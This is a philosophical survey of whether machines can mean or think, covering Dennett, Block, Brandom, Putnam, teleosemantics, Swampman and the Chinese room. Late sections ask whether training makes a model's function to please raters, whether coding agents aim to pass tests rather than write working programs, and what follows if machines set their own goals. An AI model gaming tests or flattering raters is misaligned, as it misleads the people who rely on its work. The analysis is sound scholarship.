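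Davidson first dropped the human competitor from Turing's test, because an object might think and still be easy to tell from a person. He accepted that a long run of sensible answers could not be an accident and must come from thought. But the thought might be that of the programmer, who might have known what the words stand for and given the machine only rules for getting from some words to others.

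Davidson argued that to find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator has to see how its words are connected with things they can both observe. For example, the interrogator must be able to check whether it says "That's a dog" when there is a dog in front of it. Even this is not enough if someone has simply installed a camera and the right responses, because Davidson thought that a machine with no past dealings with dogs could not mean *dog* by the word. He objected that Turing looked at too little outward behaviour, not that Turing looked only at behaviour.

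Davidson also held that a thinker must have a great many beliefs. A computer could tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it would not know this unless it knew what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not know all this. He did not require a thinker to be made of any particular material either. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he remarked, he would keep his view of the friend and change his mind about what people can be made of.

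Davidson concluded that an artefact thinks only if a *human* interpreter can understand it, and that this requires it to resemble a person physically in important ways. This is surprising, because his argument calls for an object, an interpreter and a world they share, but gives no reason why the interpreter must be human. Another machine with the same sensors might be better able to identify what the first one was responding to. Davidson wrote elsewhere in the book that "what we could not interpret is not thought", but that claim relies on the argument about untranslatable languages and so has the same weakness.

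### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Davidson thought that we speak only metaphorically when we say that a computer plays chess. To play, it would have to want to win, and it could not want that unless it had many other desires and knew what winning was. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to defend a much less demanding view. He distinguished three ways in which an opponent might try to predict its next move:

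- From the **physical stance**, one would trace the electrical effects of one's own move through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle but would take absurdly long. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that the machine will do nothing because nobody has plugged it in.
- From the **design stance**, one would follow the instructions in the program and assume that every part does its job. One need not know what the parts are made of.
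- From the **intentional stance**, one assumes that the machine has information about the position and the goal of checkmate, and works out the most rational move. If you leave your queen where its bishop can safely take it, you should expect to lose the queen, whatever program is running.

Dennett pointed out that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so anyone who hoped to beat one had to treat it like an intelligent opponent. He thought it pointless to ask whether the machine really had beliefs and desires, since calling them something else would not change the predictions.

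Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim in *True Believers* that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On his account, one applies the stance by crediting the system with belief in the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available, and with the desires it ought to have, given its needs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the system makes mistakes. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, but Dennett applied it to creatures that do not speak.

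The word "ought" doesn't seem to bring in human standards when we interpret evolved creatures. Dennett had considered a distant planet whose inhabitants are very unlike us and perhaps perceive by radar. If natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what threatens and what sustains them, and ascribe beliefs and desires accordingly. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because we bring only the notions of rationality, perception and action. This method helps less with a machine, which may have no need to survive or reproduce, so we can't infer its goals from such needs.

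### What the Martians would miss

Dennett argued that even if believing is a matter of being predictable in a certain way, it does not depend only on who is predicting. Suppose that Martians knew all the physics and could calculate every movement we make. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, and they might see us as no more believers than thermostats are. In a passage that appears in *The intentional stance*, Dennett replied that they would be "missing something perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behaviour.

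His example was a stockbroker who telephones an order for shares. The Martians can predict the movements of her fingers and the vibrations of her vocal cords, but they do not see that she could have placed the same order by countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Someone who knows that she wants the shares can predict that she will find another telephone if hers is broken, without knowing how her fingers will move. The Martians could calculate this for any particular broken telephone, but they would not see what all the cases have in common.

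But one can find patterns in almost anything. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract but belong in physics because they are so useful. He contrasted these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is useless. Roughly, he counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. That condition does not refer to human beings, and a pattern can meet it when nobody has noticed the pattern. So if every interpreter died, what made the stockbroker's successors believers would still be there.

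Dennett allowed that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person and make different predictions, with nothing to settle which had found the person's real beliefs. Davidson objected that differing predictions prove little, because predicting what someone will do from his attitudes requires a further theory. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. He also pointed out that beliefs cause things, whereas patterns, being abstract, do not. Dennett can say that the cause is the person who has the pattern, but then it is unclear whether her belief explains what she did or only summarises it.

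The computer scientist John McCarthy thought such cases of rival interpretation were very rare. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared interpretation to breaking a code. A long message in a simple cipher almost never has two sensible solutions, and he expected that the beliefs and goals of any reasonably elaborate robot could likewise be interpreted in only one way. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot's behaviour could make sense both as playing chess and as doing the accounts. But it does not answer Quine, because his rabbits and rabbit-parts are two ways of dividing up the same message rather than two different messages.

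### Thermostats

In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to a thermostat. On his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal is that the room should be all right. He ascribed to it no beliefs about other things, such as the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and none about its own beliefs. He conceded that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them, but he thought it legitimate to do so, and thought that such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves.

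Dennett, too, was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He spoke in similar terms of clams and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground. Critics saw these examples as a reason to reject his theory. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) notes that, on Dennett's definition, a thing qualifies as an intentional system whenever treating it as rational helps us predict what it does.

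Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a condition for attributing wants that excludes thermostats. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. As with a thermostat, one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to mention what the creature wants. Now suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes have in common only that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Here the idea that it wants food unites facts that a chemist would treat separately.

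This is an improvement, and it does not favour human beings over animals or machines. But Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that "one theorist's unifying concept is another theorist's inflationary shorthand" for a list of separate reflexes. He saw no point on the scale at which genuine belief begins. He thought a perfectly rational believer was an ideal, like a frictionless bearing, which people and machines approach more or less closely. Chalmers avoids the dispute over the word "belief" by suggesting that a thermostat may lack beliefs in the ordinary sense but represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

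### Block's machine

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that converses as intelligently as you like, though all it does is look up and print stored lines. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block supposes that programmers have written out all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and stored them in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

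Block's machine would do as well as a person in Turing's test, but he thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it comes about.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If the interrogator has just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and speaks twenty times, the machine must be ready for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett stressed this in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). It shows that a real machine that passes a searching test must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers, so good conversation can still be excellent evidence of intelligence. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible machine can be a counterexample to that.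 Dennett made the same kind of claim about belief when he said that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. He must therefore either say that the machine would be a believer or add a condition about its insides.

Bennett's condition does not clearly help, since the machine's many replies have little in common except that they are sensible. Davidson has an easier answer, because the machine's words have no connection with anything outside the conversation. But if one enlarged the table to take in camera images and output movements of a robot's limbs, Davidson would have to rely on the machine's history.

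Some critics worried that judging intelligence by internal processes would lead us to reject intelligent Martians whose brains work differently from ours. Block replied that he had ruled out only one kind of process, looking up answers in a table, and had not required any other in particular. We can deny that a lookup table thinks without making the human brain the model for everything that does. But Block did not provide a general account of which processes are sufficient for intelligence.

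### Brandom and keeping score

Robert Brandom objected to Dennett in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that an interpreter must have thoughts of her own. Someone who treats a chess computer as wanting to win has a belief about the computer, and we can ask what gives that belief its content. If it has content because another interpreter could ascribe it to her, the same question arises for that interpreter. Brandom proposed instead that meaning begins in a community whose members all interpret one another.

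On Brandom's account, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Suppose Ana tells her colleagues that the export function works. They now count her as committed to whatever follows from that, for instance that one can save a file with it, and as no longer entitled to say that it crashes every time. Someone may ask for her reasons. If she ran the tests, her colleagues treat her as entitled to her claim and may repeat it on her authority. If she has no reasons, they may stop taking her word. Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game, except that each player keeps a separate score for everyone, including herself. The meaning of a sentence depends on how asserting it changes the score, that is, on what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out.

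A parrot may learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person. In Brandom's view, the parrot still doesn't mean that the thing is red, because it doesn't treat its squawk as a reason to say that the thing is coloured or not to say that it is green. A thermostat's responses also lack meaning on this view, because it doesn't treat them as reasons.

Brandom held that a whole community can be wrong, so the majority does not decide what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what Ana acknowledges from what she is really committed to. If she says that the man in the corner is harmless, and he is the thief, a colleague who knows this will count her as having said of the thief that he is harmless, though she would never put it like that. But each colleague draws this distinction from his own view of the facts, and nobody has a neutral position from which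 to check it. The account may therefore explain only what people *treat* as correct, not what *is* correct. It may also be circular, because treating Ana as committed to something looks very much like having a belief about her. Brandom answers that such treatment can begin as something people do, such as refusing to take her word the next time, before anyone can put it into words.

The members of such a community need not be human. Brandom opened his book by asking who "we" are, and answered that we are whoever can give and ask for reasons, whatever their bodies or origins. A group of programs that challenged one another's claims, and gave less weight to those that could not defend them, might qualify. But an outsider can recognise the practice only by starting to keep score along with its members, which is difficult if their reasons make no sense to us. Roden later used this difficulty against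 Brandom. Brandom granted that we can usefully ascribe beliefs to an animal that takes no part in any such practice, but he held that the content of those beliefs then derives from us. On his view, if no community had ever existed, neither the animal nor a program working alone would mean anything.

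## Meaning fixed by causes and history, from 1975

Davidson and Brandom both argued that what someone means depends on how other speakers could interpret or treat them. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that it also depends on facts that no speaker or interpreter has to know. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Suppose Oscar lived on Earth then and had a double on Twin Earth with the same sensations and habits of speech. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because each man used the word for whatever was the same kind of stuff as the liquid around him. If a traveller had handed Oscar a glass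 of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

The view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker is called externalism. Saul Kripke had defended a similar view of names in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Many philosophers had thought that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description of its bearer. Kripke objected that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, although the description fits many other people. On his account, Feynman's parents named him, other people learned the name and passed it on, and a speaker at the end of this chain still refers to Feynman. Each speaker must intend to refer to the same person as the speaker they learned the name from, so someone who calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" starts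 a new chain. Gareth Evans pointed out that this intention is not always enough to preserve a name's reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and it came to name the island because Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard.

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) extended externalism to beliefs. In its main example, a man knows a good deal about his arthritis but also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction, so he had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then supposed that the man's body and experiences had been just the same, but that doctors in his community used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His belief would then have been different, and true. The two cases differ only in how the experts he defers to use the word.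 We ordinarily take people in such cases to believe what they say, and the man himself agrees that he was wrong about his illness, which counts against the objection that he merely misunderstands a word.

None of this obviously requires human beings. A program might pick up the name "Feynman" from text as a student picks it up from a lecture. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of what others have told them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), revise Kripke's account to make it less centred on people. But the original examples all involve thinkers who already have intentions. Oscar means to name whatever is like this liquid, Kripke's speakers intend to follow one another, and Burge's patient defers to his doctor. Externalism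 shows how content depends on a thinker's surroundings once there are creatures with intentions, but it does not explain how anything came to be about anything in the first place.

### A frog that snaps at pellets

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past its eyes. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at pellets that an experimenter throws. Let R be the state of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap. Philosophers who hoped to explain content without an interpreter have argued for decades about what R represents.

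The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause R, so R represents flies. But pellets cause R too, so it must also represent pellets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the cause of any apparent mistake becomes part of the content. R would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. This is the problem of error, and it is serious because a state that nothing could make false does not represent the world as being one way rather than another. A related problem arises even when nobody makes a mistake. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog causes Scott to think of his own childhood cat, Scott's thought is about the cat, not about talk of dogs.

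Fred Dretske's account of meaning starts from information. He held that a state R carries the information that C if, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is 1. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if only visitors ring it. It would stop carrying that information if people began to make doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. Information in this sense cannot be false, so to explain how a state can misrepresent, Dretske proposed that it represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which it can fail to do.

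Suppose that in the pond where frogs evolved, only flies were small, dark and moving. R then indicated flies, and natural selection gave it control of the tongue for that reason. When a pellet later sets off R, R fails to do what it is supposed to do, so the frog is wrong. But R also indicated small dark moving things in that pond. If natural selection gave it control of the tongue for that reason instead, R does what it is supposed to do when a pellet sets it off, and the frog makes no mistake.

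Dretske saw the same difficulty in certain marine bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north and down to the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet can lure them upwards, which kills them. Whether they have made a mistake depends on whether their magnets are supposed to indicate oxygen-free mud or only the direction of the magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature definitely represents a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz or smell, there would be no fixed list of signals that R could be about instead. A frog limited to one way of detecting flies would not qualify. Barry Loewer added that learning stops at death, so the list of signals is eventually complete.

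The requirement of certainty is also hard to meet. If a few drifting seeds had triggered R in the ancestral pond, R would never have indicated flies, so natural selection could not have favoured it for indicating them.

Jerry Fodor tried to solve the problem without functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate his theory with someone's concept of a zebra. Zebras make her think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. If zebras did not make her think "zebra", painted mules would not either, but she could learn to see through the paint and still recognise zebras. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a concept refers to the things that cause it directly, not to things that cause it only because the first things do.

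The frog's responses to flies and pellets show no such asymmetry. An eye that ignored pellets of a fly's size, colour and speed would ignore flies as well. Both set off R because they are small, dark and moving, so on Fodor's theory R represents small dark moving things. On that theory the frog is right about the pellet, and would be wrong only if something different, such as an electrode, set off R.

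Since the theory depends only on what would cause what, it can apply to any machine, whatever its body or past. Its weakness is that the asymmetry seems to need an explanation. A person stops thinking "zebra" when the paint runs because she meant *zebra* all along, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor thought it enough that the dependence holds, whatever the reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also assumed an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose parts work as they should. It is hard to say how they should work without appealing to functions again.

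### What a thing is supposed to do

Ruth Millikan made functions the foundation of her theory of content, and defined them by history. Larry Wright had earlier proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. But suppose that a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. On Wright's definition, the function of his grip would be to let electricity run through him. Millikan requires a history of copying. As Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), explains it, roughly, an item has the proper function of doing Z in either of two cases:

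- It is a copy of earlier items that did Z, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of a device that itself has the function of doing Z, and that normally does Z by making such products.

Today's hearts are copies of earlier hearts, which pumped blood and so helped their owners to survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore their function. Earlier hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a function of hearts because it did nothing to keep them in existence. Since function depends on history, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Something can also have a function that most things of its kind never perform. Sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

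What a mechanism produces can have a function even when it is new. An octopus's skin may show a pattern that no octopus has shown before, and the pattern has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that made it has that function. People's intentions can also confer functions in this way. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that inherits from its user the function of driving in one particular screw.

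Millikan gets from functions to content by distinguishing the producer of a signal from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) explains this with vervet monkeys' alarm calls. When one monkey gives a certain call, the others look up, which helps them escape if there is an eagle above them. The call therefore means that there is an eagle. More generally, if a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a signal with behaviour B, the signal represents the condition C under which B brings about E.

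Most of these calls may be false alarms, set off by clouds or aeroplanes, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while a monkey that misses an eagle may die. The calls still mean *eagle*, because looking up helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle. Dretske's requirement that a signal make what it signals certain is therefore unnecessary. The other monkeys interpret the call by looking up, not by having a further thought whose content we would have to explain, so this account avoids the regress that Brandom found in Dennett's.

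Producer and consumer can be parts of one animal. In the frog, the visual system produces R, and the prey-catching system consumes it. The prey-catching system kept the frog's ancestors alive only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that R represents frog food. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake.

Karen Neander also appeals to natural selection, but she focuses on the system that produces the representation, and her conclusion is close to Fodor's. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so it cannot have evolved to respond to it. It evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so R represents those. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand does.

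Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, a species he invented, makes Millikan's choice look worse. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the kimu looking from the valley see an absence of snorf, not red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan accepts this consequence and asks how else an animal could represent food as food, when nourishment is invisible.

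The two accounts of the frog agree about evolution. Frogs survived because they responded to small dark moving things and because these were often food. Papineau thinks that in animals without distinct beliefs and desires, there may be no answer to whether R represents small dark moving things or food, and this seems acceptable in the frog's case.

Quine's problem also arises here. In the discussion of Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan objected that whatever natural relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between it and undetached parts of cows. Dan Ryder replied that the best causal explanation of why a tracking system evolved refers to whole objects, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons and do not mention undetached parts of protons. This reply is good if some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, which Quine's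 opponents generally believe anyway.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, nothing without a history can have content. Davidson accepted this in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), although his theory relied on a speaker's past dealings with things rather than on biological functions. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that his words mean nothing.

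Many people find this incredible. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, sets out the best argument for the view. Suppose a man has a heart attack just as a replica of him appears by chance, with the same blocked artery. On this view, something is wrong with the man because his heart is supposed to pump, but nothing is wrong with the replica because none of its parts are supposed to do anything. If its parts can't work rightly or wrongly, its brain states can't be correct or incorrect either. Dretske made the same point with a chance duplicate of his old car. The duplicate's fuel gauge never moves, which looks like a fault, but it isn't one because nobody designed the gauge to measure anything.

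The car example is more convincing than the heart example. The human replica is in pain and about to die, which seems enough to make him ill, wherever he came from.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. XYZ would not be water even if everyone took it for water, because water turned out to be H₂O. Similarly, if the best theory of real thinkers shows that content depends on history, then Swampman's states have no content, however he seems. This is a fair argument, but it relies heavily on the theory. Fodor thought that science should classify states by what they can cause, and Swampman's brain can cause whatever Davidson's could. Defenders of the historical view answer that biologists do not classify in this way, since they count a failed kidney as a kidney.

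Consciousness is a harder problem for the view that history fixes meaning. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman can see red. It then seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content, even though he has no history. Dretske avoided the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious.

Lalor proposes a compromise. Suppose that Swampman appears already waving away a fly. He will soon stop if there is no fly, as a person would, but if there is one, his hand follows it and he keeps waving because it is there. Lalor thinks that from then on the states that control his hand are about the fly. On this view, what a state is about still depends on its history, though a second of history may be enough.

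### Whether training is a kind of selection

Swampman is imaginary, but trained machines are real, and they too have no evolutionary past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the question of whether learning or design can give their states functions, as evolution does for animals. Most teleosemanticists already accept that learning can give an animal's states functions, since much of what animals know is not innate.

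Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare natural selection with a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Suppose a machine chooses between two responses, A and B, with probability proportional to their weights, which both start at 1. Each time a response succeeds, its weight goes up by 1. If only A ever succeeds, the chance of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, then to 3/4 and 4/5. The same numbers apply to a population that starts with one animal of each type, in which only type A has young. Learning raises the chance that the machine will respond with A, just as natural selection raises the chance that an animal we meet will be an A.

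Developers train language models mainly by gradient descent, which is less like this. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the procedure measures the error and changes each weight a little:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error).

The slope shows which way to change the weight to reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that these changes, unlike mutations, are not random. They think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because both processes provide a standard for what counts as working normally.

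Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it changes a single network and does not breed from the best of many. Justin Garson has argued that selection can happen without copying, when some things last and others do not. If so, training selects a disposition within the network, such as the disposition to answer a certain question in a certain way, rather than the network itself.

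Gradient descent also fits Millikan's account awkwardly. On her account, copies must exist because of what earlier items *did*, but a gradient step changes a weight because of what the change *would* do, before the altered network has done anything. This hardly matters for dispositions that have lasted through thousands of steps, since each has reduced the error many times and training would probably have altered it otherwise. But a disposition that appeared in the last step has no record of reducing the error.

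One could instead treat the network, like the octopus's pattern, as the product of a device, in this case the training procedure. But that procedure is a tool, and like the screwdriver it gets its function from the people who use it. The network's functions, and any content it had, would then come from human intentions.

Engineers copy a trained model's weights because the original worked, so on either account the copy, unlike Swampman, inherits the original's functions. But if a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model, it would have no functions, even though it would give the same answers. It is also unclear when an ordinary network acquires its functions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains content only in a system that already uses its internal states in an organised way, which an untrained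 network does not.

### Predicting, pleasing or succeeding

Even if training gives a model functions, we still have to say which ones. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers saw children playing with it and developed it for that use, adding colours and moulds. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and never reformulated it to lubricate better, so displacing water is still its only function. By this standard, a model gains new functions through further training, but not just because people use it for something. Dennett, by contrast, thought that moving a vending machine to another country could change what its states mean.

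Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an example to show how a model's training affects whether its answer counts as a success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people have heard, and a model asked for the capital still answers "Warsaw". If its developers trained it only to predict text, it has succeeded, because "Warsaw" is still what people are most likely to write. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to identify any function in such training that involves the world beyond words. But developers often train a model further on human judgements of its answers. Raters rank the answers for honesty and helpfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide the training. Williams argues that a model trained this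 way has the function of answering truly, so answering "Warsaw" is now a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish such a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from its ultimate function, producing true statements.

However, the raters in this example would have approved of "Warsaw" too. Training rewards false answers that raters believe and penalises true ones that they reject. The frog's ancestors survived because flies were food, and catching flies without nourishment would not have helped them. Similarly, high scores strengthened the model's dispositions, and true answers with low scores would not have done so. Millikan's reasoning about frog food therefore suggests that the model's function is to please the raters, or merely to raise the score. Williams could reply that raters often approve of answers because they are true. That is correct, but training rewarded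 those true answers because raters approved of them, and its history includes both the link from truth to approval and the link from approval to reward.

The same problem affects agents that carry out tasks. Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests. Suppose every program that passed also worked. To decide whether the agent's function is to write working programs or to pass tests, we could ask which property caused the reward. Asking about causes helps with hearts, which natural selection can favour for pumping and not for thumping even though the two always go together. It doesn't settle the agent's function, because the programs usually passed because they worked, and the agent was rewarded because they passed, so both properties were causes. This is the same problem as the frog's, but it matters more here because the two functions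 require different behaviour as soon as an agent finds a way to pass a test with a broken program.

New goals raise a separate difficulty. On Papineau's theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone might want to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots as horns, which probably nobody has ever wanted before. Codex's design tool did not exist before Codex's run either, so no earlier success in building it can have given Codex's states their content. The natural reply is that such a goal has parts, and each part has a history. Teleosemanticists would then have to explain how the parts combine, which they have not done in any detail.

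### A machine that redesigns itself

In these theories, content does not depend on a human judge. The frog's state had its content before anyone studied frogs, and a machine's past would determine its functions even if nobody could reconstruct that past. The theories are not modelled on people either, since their standard examples are frogs, monkeys and bacteria.

People become a source of content again when these theories are applied to machines, because people do the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes users' demands as the selective pressure on AI systems, and concludes that these systems have only acquired preferences, not values of their own. But selection by people does not show that the resulting content is borrowed. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and we do not think that a dog's perception of a sheep is really the shepherd's. The content would be borrowed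 if it came from people's intentions, as a screwdriver's function does, and in training it is hard to separate selection from intention.

A machine that set its own goals would weaken the connection to human purposes. *Subjective functions* (2025) looks for a way to derive an agent's objective from the agent itself rather than from a designer. Suppose such a machine chose a new objective and trained its successor on it. The successor's functions would come from that training and from the first machine's aims. People would be part of the successor's history, but they might not have wanted any of the things it is supposed to do. Many biologists and philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions, so they say a penguin's flippers are for swimming, although its ancestors' wings were for flight. By that rule, human purposes would eventually have no bearing on the functions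 of such machines.

The machine might also rewrite itself in an afternoon. A part it designed for a purpose would have that function at once, as the octopus's pattern does, provided the machine's purpose already had content. A part that arose by accident would have no function until the machine kept it because of its effects. Two machines could therefore have the same code and behave the same way while only one of them had goals. Nobody could tell which one by examining them, but the difference would not matter for predicting what they would do next.

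## Whether machine meaning is borrowed from people, from 1980

Teleosemanticists can allow that a computer has content of its own if it has the right history. John Searle thought that no computer could have such content merely by running a program, whatever the program did and however its makers had produced it. His argument applied to programs of every kind, whereas Block's argument about conversation, published a year later, covered only machines that look up stored answers.

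In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle used as his example a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate it, but a program with enough stored information about restaurants can answer that he did not. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind.

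### The Chinese room

Searle, who could not read Chinese, imagined himself shut in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass him more characters, and he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to choose which ones to pass back. He does not know that he is receiving stories and questions, or that he is sending out answers. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think a Chinese speaker is answering them, even though he does not know what any of the characters mean.

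The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the narrow argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to whatever runs it.
2. Searle could run any such program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle later put a more general argument in the form of axioms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports from his 1990 version:

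1. Programs are formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Minds have states with content.
3. Dealing with symbols by their shapes is not enough to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. David Chalmers parodied the argument by pointing out that a recipe is also formal, and formal rules are not enough to make anything crumbly, yet following a recipe makes a crumbly cake. Similarly, a running program is a physical process with effects, unlike a program that is only written down. The parody is a fair warning against assuming too quickly that what is true of a program is true of the machine running it. But Searle could use the comparison to support his own view, because the ingredients matter too, and following the same steps with wet sand would not make a cake.

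Searle added that brains cause minds, and concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. This requires only that the thing be able to do whatever brains do to produce minds, and Searle allowed that Martians with a different chemistry, or a machine that people had built, might be able to do it. He thought that human beings and many animals clearly think, but he did not think that thought required human biology.

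In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room story as close to science fiction, because no program could hold such a conversation. Language models now can, so that objection no longer applies. A person could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand, though for a model with 100 billion weights each token would take about 200 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 6,000 years at one a second. Dennett thought that speed matters, because a creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent. But Searle's question was about understanding, and if we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood English.

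### Three replies

According to the **systems reply**, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle also argued that if taking something in, processing it and putting something out were enough for understanding, we would have to say that his stomach understands too.

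The first answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in him does. Jack Copeland pointed out that when we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains may solve equations that most of us could not. David Cole imagined people outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not describe Searle, because his memories and opinions have no effect on them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his sincere report that he understands nothing is not evidence about whether anyone else does.

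Neither point shows that somebody else *does* understand, and Searle was right that his opponents could not simply insist on it. The right lesson to draw from the Chinese room seems to be the one in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), that we need to explain how a whole system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

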